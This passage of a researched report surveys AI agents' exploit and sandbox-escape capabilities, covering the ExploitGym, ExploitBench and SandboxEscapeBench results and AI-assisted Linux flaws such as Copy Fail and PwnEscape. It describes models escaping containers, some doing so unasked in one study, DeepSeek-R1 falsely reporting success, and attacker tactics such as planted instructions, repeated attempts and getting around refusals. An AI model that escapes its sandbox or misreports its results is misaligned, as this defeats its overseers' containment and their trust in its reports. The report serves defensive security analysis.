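Scores also varied between runs. In that run, Mythos Preview had 127 successes after two hours, 30 fewer than in the main test under the same limit, so its lead of 37 over GPT-5.5 is not very reliable. The two models also solved some different tasks, with 56 solved only by Mythos Preview and 26 only by GPT-5.5. All the runs together exploited 239 of the flaws, more than a quarter, so an attacker with access to several models could do considerably better than with any one.

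Scores have risen quickly since May, but the test conditions have changed along with the models. In June, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, OpenAI reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for authorized security work, and about 26% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, which had scored 13% in Wang and colleagues' test. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 42.4% for the GPT-6 Astra model and 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both without a time limit. It also reported 30.4% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The highest score so far is 48.5%, for GPT-6 Cyber in November, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026).

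The task list has also changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes a version with 869 tasks, 186 of them in the kernel. In Anthropic's runs, the model under test judged whether its own exploits used the intended flaw, which is a weaker check than the two judges and human referees of the original test.

All of these newer scores are totals, so a model could raise its score substantially without getting better at kernel exploits. Other evidence suggests that kernel results have improved. OpenAI reports that experts who tested GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards found it could write privilege escalation exploits for hardened operating systems, and OpenAI's search in November produced working exploits for 948 Linux flaws.

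### ExploitBench, and whether the models remember the answers

ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University, is narrower than ExploitGym but stricter in some ways. It covers 41 flaws, all in V8. The agent also gets the patch, and has 300 turns instead of a time limit, with the defences on from the start. The test grades 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes, rather than giving a single pass or fail. Ordinary programs check each capability, without an AI judge.

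Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview reached the top grade on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, but one did on two flaws with a private harness. The top grade is comparable to taking over a single browser tab, so an attacker would still have to escape the outer sandbox that the operating system puts around the tab.

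By September GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench. But its flaws, reported from 2024 onwards, were already public, so a model may have read about them in training. OpenAI therefore made a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws of June to August 2026. Astra scored 39% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits. Astra's score may have dropped partly because it could no longer rely on memory, and partly because some of the new flaws may not allow code execution at all. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws besides those it was given.

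ExploitGym also consists of old flaws, so the same doubt applies, but memory can't explain all of its results. Wang and colleagues describe how GPT-5.4 exploited a V8 flaw that dates from October 2025, after the model's training data ended. The agent started with an input that crashed a developer version of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the normal version. It worked out how to make the flaw dangerous in the normal version too, and had a complete exploit after 71 minutes, at a cost of $15.80. With the defences back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer exploit the flaw.

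In a similar case from ExploitBench, Mythos Preview wrote an unusually reliable exploit for a flaw that people had previously exploited only with some luck. Lee had once privately discussed the same approach with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, but they dropped it because it seemed too complex. Lee knew of no public description that the model could have copied.

### What ExploitGym leaves out

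ExploitGym begins after someone has found the flaw and worked out how to trigger it. It doesn't cover Windows, iOS or Android, and it gives no credit for partial progress. But it probably understates what agents can do in other ways, since each had one attempt per task and no specialist tools for writing exploits.

Other tests cover some of the missing stages. FrontierCyber, described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, uses real software and hardware without planted flaws, so the agent may have to find a new flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% in each of the first three categories. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an attack on a whole simulated network with no deliberate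 way in. Both models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed.

ExploitGym also doesn't require the agent to avoid detection. A failed kernel exploit often crashes the machine, and in the test the agent just asks for a reset. On a programmer's laptop or a company's server, repeated crashes would attract attention. But an attacker who knows which kernel the victim runs can practise on a copy and use only the finished exploit on the real machine.

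## The SandboxEscapeBench test of breaking out of containers

An agent may be able to escape a container without a new kernel exploit if whoever set up the container gave it too many rights, or if the machine lacks a patch that came out years ago. In March 2026, Marchand and colleagues from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published SandboxEscapeBench, which measures how often agents find and use such weaknesses. The agent gets only a command line inside the container and normally has to find the weakness itself, whereas ExploitGym gave it a description of a flaw and an input that triggered it.

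### Eighteen flawed containers

SandboxEscapeBench has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness planted in it. Four of the weaknesses are in orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. Eight are in the container runtime (the software that creates each container) or its settings. The other six are in the kernel or in the way the container shares it.

The tasks also differ in the source of the weakness, which matters more for the results. In eight tasks, the software works as intended, but the machine's owner has given the container too much access, such as control of Docker itself or permission to change the host's configuration files. In the other ten, the machine runs old software with a flaw, such as Dirty Cow, that became public between 2016 and 2024. No task requires the agent to discover a new flaw, and the researchers have a script that solves each one.

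The flag is a file in the surrounding virtual machine, which AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes as hardened. Relying on that outer layer seemed safer in March than it did after Trail of Bits reported escapes in August.

The agent starts from a strong position, usually as root in the container and with an internet connection, but without a search tool. Its instructions state that it is in a container, must escape, and is helping an ethical security company. Nobody is monitoring it, so it doesn't have to avoid detection. The only limit is on how many tokens, or fragments of words, it can read and write.

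These conditions test what an agent can do when someone directs it to escape, but they don't show what it would do unasked. To study unasked escapes, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Recent models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases.

A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5, based on how long the task would take a professional who knows container escapes and can look things up. Level 1 tasks involve obvious mistakes that take less than ten minutes to exploit. Level 2 tasks need well-known techniques and take up to half an hour. Level 3 tasks need knowledge of a specific weakness or several steps, and level 4 tasks involve complex flaws that need research. Level 5 tasks involve kernel exploits and similarly deep attacks, and take one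 to two hours.

The boundaries between levels are rough. Three of the level 3 tasks have longer time estimates than either of the two level 4 tasks. Two more experts rated the 18 tasks independently, and one matched the first expert's ratings on only 11 tasks and the other on only 10, though neither ever differed from the first by more than two levels.

### The first results

Marchand and colleagues gave nine models five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best, each succeeding in about half of its attempts. They solved every task at levels 1 and 2 on all five attempts. At level 3 they succeeded in about 40% of attempts, and the first version of the paper reported no successes at levels 4 and 5. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

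In one attempt at level 3, Opus 4.5 first looked for a way to control Docker and found none. It then tried to open the host's disk directly, but the system refused. Next, it checked the container's rights and noticed an unusual one that lets a program read files regardless of their permissions. It remembered a published attack from 2014 that uses this right and wrote a program to carry it out. The program failed, but Opus 4.5 fixed it and read the flag. The whole attempt took 47 commands.

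Escape rates differed much more clearly between bad settings and old software flaws than between levels. GPT-5 escaped in 39 of 40 attempts when the container's settings were wrong, but in only 5 of 49 when it had to use an old flaw. All five of those escapes used Dirty Pipe, a Linux kernel flaw from 2022. Careless settings were therefore a far bigger risk than missing patches for someone running containers in early 2026, at least against these models.

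Some of the lower scores reflect refusals as much as lack of skill. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, well below the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suspect that changes in training weakened its skills as an agent. But in 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its tokens, and nearly half of its attempts included some kind of refusal. An attacker who got around those refusals might get better results.

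The two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, each succeeded 16% of the time, and only on containers with bad settings. DeepSeek-R1 also falsely reported success in 70% of the failures the researchers examined, so an attacker using it would have had to check its work.

### Larger budgets and hints

Success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget. Raising the budget from 100,000 to a million tokens therefore adds about as many percentage points as raising it from 10,000 to 100,000. An attacker can keep improving the success rate by using more tokens, but each further gain of the same size requires a much larger increase.

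This is an average over very different tasks, and a single task may not follow it. In the task that Opus 4.5 solved with the 2014 attack, successful attempts all used a similar number of tokens. An agent that stops short of that number fails, so one long attempt is better than several short ones. In a level 2 task where the host's running programs were visible from inside the container, successful attempts varied widely in length, so several short attempts may work better. Because some tasks need a long attempt, a model's failure on a small token budget is poor evidence that a container is safe.

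Marchand and colleagues then repeated the tests with hints that named the weakness, which separates the ability to find a weakness from the ability to exploit it. With the hints, Opus 4.5 succeeded twice as often on the hard tasks and used far fewer tokens. So on some of those tasks, it could already exploit the weakness but had not identified it.

The hints improved GPT-5's results when it had fewer than about 100,000 tokens, but hardly changed them when it had more. Marchand and colleagues suggest that exploring without a hint may have given GPT-5 information about the container that it needed later, and that the hint made it narrow its search too soon, but they did not test this explanation. The result for Opus 4.5 matters more in practice, because many machines run the same standard software. An attacker who knows what the victim has installed can include that information in the planted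 instructions.

### Trying again

An attempt costs about $1, so an attacker can afford to make several. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success, as at level 3, and the attempts are independent, the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.6^5, or about 8%. An attacker who spends about $5 on five attempts therefore has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

However, attempts on the same container are not independent. The 40% is an average over seven containers. Opus 4.5 escaped from two of them in all five attempts, from a third in four of five, and from the other four in none. Four more attempts on one of those four would not have helped an attacker, because each would have used the same model, with the same knowledge, against the same obstacle. If an attacker picked one of the seven containers at random and tried five times, the chance of getting out would be about three in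 seven, or 43%.

The 92% figure is more accurate for an attacker with many victims. If five machines each have one of the seven weaknesses, picked at random, one attempt on each gives a 92% chance of breaking out of at least one container. An attacker who plants instructions on a popular web page is in roughly this position. An attacker with a single victim does better to change something between attempts, such as the hint, the budget or, if possible, the model.

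### Newer models

Within months, an AI model could solve the level 4 and 5 tasks. In an updated version of the paper, Marchand and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once and succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts (84%).

Two success rates are reported for the older Opus 4.5, 49% and 56%, without an explanation of the difference. The detailed results suggest that the first counts attempts and the second counts tasks. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44 of 90 planned attempts (49%) and solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once (56%). A third figure, 52%, apparently excludes attempts interrupted by errors. Opus 4.5 can therefore be fairly compared with Mythos Preview by successful attempts, 49% against 84%, or by tasks solved at least once, 10 against 18.

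One of the ten tasks is at level 5, where the first version of the paper reported no successes. While building the test, the researchers found Opus 4.5 solving this task with Dirty Cow instead of the intended flaw. They may have treated such escapes differently in the two versions, but this is a guess.

The table below separates attempts on containers with bad settings from attempts on containers with old flaws.

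| Model | Token limit per attempt | Success with bad settings (8 tasks) | Success with old flaws (10 tasks) | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 35% | 0% | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 98% | 10% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 13% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 38% | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 90% | 44% | 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 98% | 74% | 18 |

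The leading models could already exploit nearly all the insecure settings, so almost all the progress was in exploiting old, unpatched flaws. An unpatched flaw was a modest risk with GPT-5, but with Mythos Preview it was nearly as dangerous as an insecure setting.

Part of the progress may come from a higher token limit instead of skill, because the newer models had 40 times as many tokens per attempt. The results don't show how GPT-5 would have done with 100 million tokens, or Mythos Preview with 2.5 million. But the three newer models in the table had the same limit, and Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of the other two on old flaws.

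The human difficulty ratings were also a poor guide to what is hard for an AI. Mythos Preview succeeded in 87% of attempts at level 5 but only 30% at level 4, where Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never succeeded. Both level 4 tasks require the agent to work out what another program on the host is doing, in environments the researchers built themselves. The level 5 tasks use flaws with published exploits, which a model may have seen in training. For one of them, a ready-made exploit was also in a folder the agent could open, at least during development.

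Mythos Preview did much better on kernel flaws in SandboxEscapeBench than in ExploitGym. It succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts on the five SandboxEscapeBench tasks that use a flaw in the kernel's own code, but on only 12 of the 193 kernel flaws in ExploitGym. This is partly because Marchand and colleagues chose weaknesses for which reproducible exploits were available, which many of ExploitGym's flaws lack. Adapting a known attack is much easier than devising a new one, and it is enough against machines that haven't been patched.

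### When the sandbox crashes

Mythos Preview failed 14 times, and each time the sandbox had stopped responding. This also happened in 20 of Opus 4.6's 31 failures and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. In some cases the agent crashed the whole virtual machine, typically with a kernel exploit that went wrong. More often it broke something inside it, such as the container or the software that runs the container. Some agents deleted a file that they needed.

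The crashes usually came early. In half of Mythos Preview's failures, the sandbox broke within about the first 16% of the agent's turns, and in half of GPT-5.5's, it broke within the first 5%. The agent then spent the rest of the attempt sending commands to a machine that could no longer carry them out, so a large budget didn't help after a crash.

These failures are therefore weak evidence that the containers were secure. An agent that crashes a kernel may have reached the right flaw and made a small error in exploiting it. If SandboxEscapeBench had let agents reset the target, as ExploitGym does, Mythos Preview would probably have scored above 84%, though nobody knows by how much.

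In a real attack, a crash attracts attention and cuts off the agent's command line, so the attacker loses access to the machine. The owner may then find the planted instructions or install the missing patch. An agent that has to find out what is wrong with an unfamiliar container can't practise on a copy, so it experiments on the real machine.

This gives less protection if the system restarts failed containers automatically, as many do. The attacker gets another attempt if the agent then resumes the same task and reads the same web page. Retrying is more useful here than on Opus 4.5's four hopeless tasks, because Mythos Preview had solved each of these tasks at least once. It succeeded in two of five attempts on one level 4 task, so the 40% in the calculation above is a reasonable estimate for that single container. Anyone who runs coding agents should therefore investigate an unexplained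 crash before restarting the container.

### Patched and well-configured containers

None of the 18 tasks puts the agent in a patched container with sensible settings. The test shows that containers fail if their owners set them up badly or leave old flaws unpatched, and that the agent can often find the problem without being told what it is. It doesn't show whether a container without such a weakness would also fail, or how many real containers have one, although AISI notes that such bad settings easily arise in programmers' tools and quickly built prototypes.

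In March, Marchand and colleagues concluded that up-to-date, correctly configured containers were still adequate for the models of the time, noting that no agent had discovered a new flaw. That supports their conclusion only weakly. The best models failed in about half of their attempts and could have used a new flaw in those, but in the other half they already had an easier way out and no reason to look for a new flaw. The conclusion also applied only to models that have since been overtaken, and researchers have used AI to find new flaws that break patched systems.

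The same paper advises developers to treat "plain Docker isolation" as insufficient by default. This advice and the seemingly opposite conclusion can both be right if correct configuration is rare or hard to confirm. Security specialists built the test and still left four unintended routes to the flag, which suggests that correct configuration is hard to confirm.

Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored article by the security company Escape, reports a small test that did include well-configured containers. Escape put four newer Claude models in eleven containers, nine of them badly configured and two hardened. One of the hardened containers was an ordinary container, and the other was protected by gVisor. The company ran 63 attempts with a budget of $2 each. The three stronger models escaped from all of the badly configured containers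 except the hardest, and Claude Opus 5.5 escaped from that one too. No model escaped from either hardened container.

This supports the view that good settings make a real difference, but the test was too small to show that hardened containers are safe. Only about a dozen of the attempts seem to have been on hardened containers, and an agent with a 20% chance of escaping each time would still fail twelve times in a row about 7% of the time. The agents also gave up early. When a stronger model couldn't find a way out, it stopped after trying between 7 and 22 things. An attacker looking for a new kernel flaw would spend far more than $2. OpenAI spent enough per exploited Linux flaw to pay for 640 of this test's attempts.

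There is even less evidence on how much safer a stronger sandbox would be. Rashidi surveyed 39 papers on the security of coding agents and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. SandboxEscapeBench covers only containers. Escape's test included gVisor, but it can't show whether gVisor is safer than a hardened ordinary container, because the agents escaped from neither.

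## Linux flaws found with AI that break containers and virtual machines

Good settings and quick patching protect a container only against known flaws, and no task in SandboxEscapeBench required a new one. Starting in April 2026, researchers working with AI published new Linux kernel flaws that made it possible to escape even well-maintained containers. One of these flaws also allowed escape from the microVMs that cloud companies use to run code they don't trust. The AI's share of the work varied widely and was usually smaller than the headlines suggested.

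### Copy Fail

On 29 April the security company Theori published Copy Fail, a Linux flaw listed as CVE-2026-31431. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) reports that a 732-byte script used the flaw to give an ordinary user root access. Theori ran the script unchanged on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and SUSE, and it worked on all four. Theori tested only those four, so the claim that the script works on essentially every Linux distribution shipped since 2017 is an inference from the age of the faulty code.

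Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory, in the page cache, to avoid rereading them from disk. Copy Fail let any user change the cached copy of any file they could read, four bytes at a time. Some of those files are programs that run with root privileges whoever starts them, so a user who can alter one can take control of the machine. The file on disk stays the same, so a security tool that checks files on disk doesn't detect the change. A restart removes the change, according to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*.

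The attack is also unusually reliable. Copy Fail is a logic error, and the exploit works on the first attempt, so the machine's owner gets no crash to investigate. Exploiting Dirty Cow, a 2016 flaw, required lucky timing and sometimes crashed the machine.

Three changes to the kernel, each reasonable by itself, combined to create the flaw. In 2011 a component for encrypting network traffic began to use its caller's memory as scratch space, which did no harm at the time. In 2015 ordinary programs gained a way to pass cached files to this kind of encryption code, but only for reading. In 2017 a developer made the code faster by using the same memory for input and output, and after that the scratch writes could land in a cached file. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, suggests that nobody noticed because experts who review encryption code look for weaknesses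 in the encryption, while this flaw concerned where the memory had come from.

Theori's staff found Copy Fail with Xint Code, the company's AI tool for scanning source code. The idea came from Taeyang Lee, a researcher who knew the kernel's encryption code from work for Google's kernelCTF programme. Lee had noticed that an ordinary program could hand this code cached copies of read-only files, and suspected that few people had looked for flaws there. The staff gave Xint Code a three-sentence prompt that named the code to examine, asked for every path that a user's program could reach, and passed on Lee's observation. The scan took about an hour, and Copy Fail was its most serious finding.

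Bugcrowd's post describes this as "one prompt, one hour", which is accurate, but the hour doesn't include Lee's earlier research, and the prompt contained roughly half of the discovery. Xint Code still had to find the one encryption component that writes outside its own area and connect that with the cached files. People had failed to do so for almost nine years, so this was an achievement, but the task was much narrower than searching the kernel with no idea what to look for.

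Bugcrowd's writer argues that such a tool could plausibly produce useful results for people with far less experience. Copy Fail is poor evidence for that, since the hint came from a specialist. Anthropic's scans in the spring are better evidence because they used a general request to find a vulnerability. Theori's account of Lee's part is credible because the company sells Xint Code and had an incentive to play that part down. Im doesn't say who or what wrote the 732-byte script, what the scan cost, or how many of its other reports were false alarms. The scan also found other serious flaws, including another that gives root access.

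For comparison, Bugcrowd notes that Zerodium, a company that bought secret flaws, offered up to $500,000 for a high-end Linux exploit before it went quiet in early 2025.

### Why containers were exposed and microVMs were not

A container shares the host's kernel and therefore its page cache. Several containers often start from the same stored files, and the kernel can keep a single copy for all of them. A program in one container can then alter a file that another container or the host is using.

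Bugcrowd considers three uses of containers especially exposed: cloud services that run several customers' containers on one kernel, software companies' shared build machines, and sandboxes for AI agents. Build machines automatically compile and test changes to a program, sometimes including changes proposed by strangers, so a stranger could put the exploit in a proposed change and reach the other work on the machine. Because the exploit script was public, an attacker who had taken over someone's AI agent through planted instructions only needed the agent to run a short program, not invent an exploit.

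gVisor was safe because the code with which it answers a sandboxed program's requests doesn't contain the faulty component. Firecracker was safe because each microVM has its own page cache, so the exploit can't change the host's cached files. E2B, which sells sandboxes with separate kernels, also leaves the component out of those kernels, so that the exploit has nothing to attack even there. E2B and other sandbox companies gain customers from such comparisons, but in this case the architecture bears them out.

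Containers could also be protected against this flaw. Few programs need the faulty component, and owners who had already blocked access to it were protected before anyone knew of the flaw. Restrictive settings are hard to tailor to a coding agent, but one of the better arguments for them is that they can stop attacks that the person choosing the settings didn't foresee.

Everyone else needed a patch. Theori told the kernel's security team about the flaw on 23 March, and the fix was in the main Linux source code by 1 April, four weeks before the flaw and the script became public. But a machine is protected only once its distribution ships the fix and its owner installs it. On the day of publication, Bugcrowd advised owners to patch within 24 hours if untrusted programs could reach the component. E2B told customers of container-based services to ask how long their provider's machines had been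 exposed. Tenable gives Copy Fail a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, which is high but not critical. The score reflects that an attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine, which anyone who has taken over an agent there can do.

Dirty Frag and Fragnesia are related flaws that matter here because of what they break, whether or not AI found them. Dirty Frag also lets a program overwrite cached files without relying on lucky timing. *Dirty Frag*, a post by a company that runs other people's code, reports that the company's sandbox held in a test on a deliberately unpatched kernel. According to the post, such an exploit "doesn't need to escape the container", because it acts on the kernel underneath. Dirty Cow and Dirty Pipe had already exposed the same weakness of containers, so Copy Fail is not an isolated case.

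### A flaw that two searches found

STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of what AI contributed to another kernel exploit. The flaw, CVE-2026-53264, was in traffic control, the part of the kernel that decides when and in what order to send network packets. One part of the kernel could free a record while another was still looking it up. An attacker could use this to become root, but had to make several events coincide within a tiny fraction of a second.

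Lee Jia Jie found the flaw during an internship at STAR Labs, a security firm in Singapore. It was Jia Jie's first work on the Linux kernel, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*. AI helped find the bug, write a program that crashed the kernel to prove the bug was real, and make the events coincide more often. Several improvements cut the wait for a success from more than 15 minutes to about five seconds.

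Jia Jie doesn't list the next stage, turning the crash into control of memory, among the tasks AI sped up. In Anthropic's reports from the spring, Claude completed that stage by itself. STAR Labs doesn't name the model Jia Jie used, so the difference may come from the model, how Jia Jie chose to work, or both. Jia Jie found the AI useful for trying things quickly but "still lacking in reasoning ability", and regretted not having studied the kernel's internals more.

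The finished exploit succeeded in all ten runs on Jia Jie's laptop, taking 9 to 111 seconds. It threatens fewer machines than Copy Fail does, because an attacker has to adjust it for each kernel version and it works only where ordinary users can create user namespaces, a feature that ExploitGym switched off as one of its defences. A container that forbids this should stop the exploit, unless its owner has granted the same network rights another way. STAR Labs tested the exploit on a desktop system, not from inside a container.

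Jia Jie had prepared it for TyphoonPwn, a hacking contest in May, but was drawn to go eighth of 11 entrants. Three earlier entrants won the prizes, and the organizers closed the category. Jia Jie then learned that an AI system called KyleBot had reported the same flaw two days before the contest, and was not very surprised, since AI had found the flaw "without much extra context".

The flaw had been in Linux for two or three years before two searches with AI found it at nearly the same time. One case can't show how often this happens, but if it is common, anyone who keeps such a flaw secret or is slow to fix it must expect others to find it soon.

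### PwnEscape and the Vercel challenge

A virtual machine keeps an attacker who has taken over the guest's kernel away from the host, except for whatever the owner shares with the guest. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reports that researchers at Accomplish AI used a Linux flaw, CVE-2026-46331, to get Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent out of a virtual machine on a Mac. The agent could then reach SSH keys and other credentials. A flaw in the guest's Linux kernel can't by itself give anyone control of a Mac, which runs a different kernel. Accomplish AI advises users to restrict the agent's access to folders, so the agent probably got out through folders that the Mac shared with the guest. If so, the exploit removed controls inside the virtual machine, and the hypervisor did not fail.

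PwnEscape, or CVE-2026-99999, is more serious because it attacks the host's own kernel. It came out of a public test of a carefully isolated sandbox. On 18 August 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face incident became public, the cloud company Vercel offered a total of $1 million to people who could break Vercel Sandbox, its service for running untrusted code, including code written by AI agents. According to IT Brief New Zealand, each sandbox is a Firecracker microVM with a container inside it. Vercel relies only on the microVM for security and assumes that an attacker may control both the container and the guest's kernel. An exploit like Copy Fail would therefore give an attacker only the access that Vercel already assumes they may have.

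Vercel required entrants to demonstrate an attack on the service itself, not just argue from the source code, because "we need to see the boundary break". The company's chief technology officer had already used an open-weight model to attack the sandbox. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* reports that the model explored the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine to test its ideas, and wrote a fuzzer, but did not escape.

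Yibelo's *PwnEscape* reports that within three days the security firm pwn.ai found a flaw in the part of the host's kernel that handles network packets from virtual machines. The kernel checks a packet's header and later fills in a checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors. A virtual machine could give the wrong location for the checksum, which made the kernel overwrite part of the header it had already checked and then trust the altered version.

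This mistake was outside the hypervisor. Firecracker simulates only a few devices, but that didn't help because guests with a network connection on Vercel's machines still sent their packets through the host's Linux kernel. Pwn.ai found no careless setting that could explain the result, and judged the sandbox to be more hardened than is normal in the industry.

### How much of PwnEscape was the AI's work

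Pwn.ai used a harness called Omega-Pwn, which tracked ideas, failed experiments and evidence over long periods and let several investigations run at once. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning. It read the kernel's source code, explored possible attacks and checked assumptions.

The researchers had previously studied flaws in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and this time they looked beyond it. They asked whether the kernel might change a packet after making a security decision about it, which nearly describes the flaw they found. Yibelo writes that "Humans led the research", and told a reporter that the team had directed the investigation, challenged the model's findings and tested the interesting ones on its own machines. Pwn.ai sells security testing with AI, so it had no motive to exaggerate the human contribution.

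The work on Copy Fail had followed a similar pattern. In both cases experts chose a promising question that few others had asked, and the AI searched a large amount of code for the answer. Copy Fail and PwnEscape therefore show what skilled teams can do with AI, but they are little evidence of what a beginner could do with it. Even so, the experts may not have been essential. The engineer at Trail of Bits gave GPT-5.6-Cyber far less direction when it attacked an ordinary virtual machine, and the model still escaped twice.

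In those three days, the team only found the flaw, which at first looked like a way to read 32 bytes of the host's memory. Turning it into control of the host took longer, but no more than about six weeks, since Yibelo was publicly describing a full escape by early October.

### What Vercel confirmed

The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) covers both Vercel's report on the challenge and Yibelo's claims, which agree on the main facts. Yibelo read memory from the hosts of Vercel's live service. Each packet could leak about 32 bytes, and the guest could send any number of packets. Reading a gigabyte would take more than 33 million packets, even if every packet returned different bytes.

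Yibelo demonstrated the more serious results only on pwn.ai's own machines, which were set up to match Vercel's. The researchers crashed a host and every sandbox on it with two packets, and they also ran code on a host as root. Yibelo said this was "not a claim of root command execution in any vendor's production environment".

Vercel said that none of the entrants demonstrated access to its customers' data, The Hacker News reports. An attacker with more time might still have found some, because a host's memory can contain such data.

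Accounts differed at first over where the flaw was. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, announced on 3 October that the company had confirmed "a KVM 0day". The published fix changes the kernel's networking code, which supports Yibelo's description. The location matters because somebody who inspected only KVM, the hypervisor, would never have found the flaw. Firerun also passes on a report that Vercel paid $50,000 for it, the top of the range on offer.

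The Linux kernel's own team rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. *PwnEscape* (Blanco, 2026) notes that Red Hat rated it 8.8 and Ubuntu rated it medium. An attacker must already control a program in a virtual machine on the target, so a laptop that runs no virtual machines is at little risk. For a company that rents virtual machines to strangers, the kernel team's rating is the sensible one to follow.

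The fix entered the main Linux source code on 14 October, a day before the flaw became public, and AlmaLinux offered patched kernels for testing on 16 October. Michael S. Tsirkin of Red Hat, who wrote the fix, called it "a defence in depth measure". It adds a check at five places in the networking code but postpones a fuller check of packets entering the kernel. Pwn.ai suspects that other parts of the code contain flaws of the same kind.

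In November pwn.ai published a second demonstration, Yibelo's *Firecracker VM Escape*, which describes using the same flaw to run code as root on the host of a Firecracker microVM, again on a test machine. The microVM kept running normally afterwards. When Trail of Bits tried its agent on Firecracker in the summer, it only froze the host, which an owner would notice. Pwn.ai's attack shows that an attacker can escape a microVM without freezing the host, at least if the host is unpatched.

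Data can also leave a sandbox whose kernel and hypervisor have no flaws. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security startup AIR found a separate flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter. An agent could misuse the certificates that servers use to prove their identity, and so send data to servers that the owner had not approved. The agent didn't need root access anywhere.

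### Vghost and CVE-2026-99312

Two more Linux flaws became public in October and November 2026. Both can let a guest attack its host, but under narrower conditions than PwnEscape.

| Flaw | What an attacker needs | Shown on a live service | Shown only on test machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwnEscape | Control of a guest whose packets pass through the host's Linux kernel | Reading host memory at Vercel | Crashing the host and running code on it as root |
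| Vghost, as a local user | Access to a device file that speeds up virtual machines | None reported | Root on five Linux distributions |
| Vghost, from a guest | Control of a guest with an uncommon arrangement of its virtual devices | None reported | Hijacking the program on the host that runs the guest |
| CVE-2026-99312 | Root in a guest, on an AMD host that lets guests run virtual machines of their own | Reading about 127 GB of host memory at DigitalOcean | Writing to the host kernel's memory |

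Vghost (CVE-2026-74580) is a flaw in vhost, the part of the kernel that speeds up networking and other data transfer for virtual machines. The kernel saved the result of a check on an area of memory and kept using it after a program had changed the area's address or size. The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (2026) describes the attack as reliable and says it doesn't depend on lucky timing. As with Copy Fail, the flaw resulted from a combination of separate changes, one made in 2017 and one in 2020.

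On most machines, the danger is that a local user could become root. On four of the five distributions that the flaw's discoverers tested, any local user could open the device file, but on Ubuntu only members of one group could. Docker doesn't normally pass this file into a container, so an agent in a container could use the flaw only if the owner had made the file available. The fix dates from 3 August, and the discoverers waited until 12 October to publish a full description.

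The article credits Tencent's Zhuque Lab with discovering Vghost, which the headline calls "AI-found", but that label doesn't show how the lab divided the work between people and software. Vghost is therefore much weaker evidence than Copy Fail of what AI can do, though it is good evidence that old flaws remain in the code beneath virtual machines.

There is even less reason to count CVE-2026-99312 as an AI discovery. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) credits the discovery to Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Terra Security. Unlike PwnEscape, this flaw is in the hypervisor, KVM. For each virtual machine, KVM keeps a table that defines which parts of the host's memory the machine may use. In one unusual situation, KVM continued to use this table after the kernel had freed the memory that held it. A security fix from 2022 introduced the error.

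Far more memory was exposed than at Vercel. From a virtual machine rented from the cloud company DigitalOcean, the researchers could read about 127 GB of the host's memory, which on a shared server can include the memory of other customers' virtual machines. They tried writing to the host's memory only on their own server. Machines with Intel processors were not affected, and many of the cloud companies they surveyed had not enabled the feature that the attack requires on their AMD machines. Owners who couldn't update immediately could turn that feature off.

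The official ratings again differed widely. The kernel's team scored the flaw 8.8, while Red Hat gave it a preliminary score of 5.6, assuming that an attacker could only disrupt the host. The Hacker News reports that DigitalOcean had confirmed the exploit on its own hosts and treated the flaw as critical. That is hard to reconcile with Red Hat's score, and a company that rents out virtual machines on AMD servers would have been unwise to delay the update because of the low rating.

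## OpenAI's search that produced 948 root exploits for Linux

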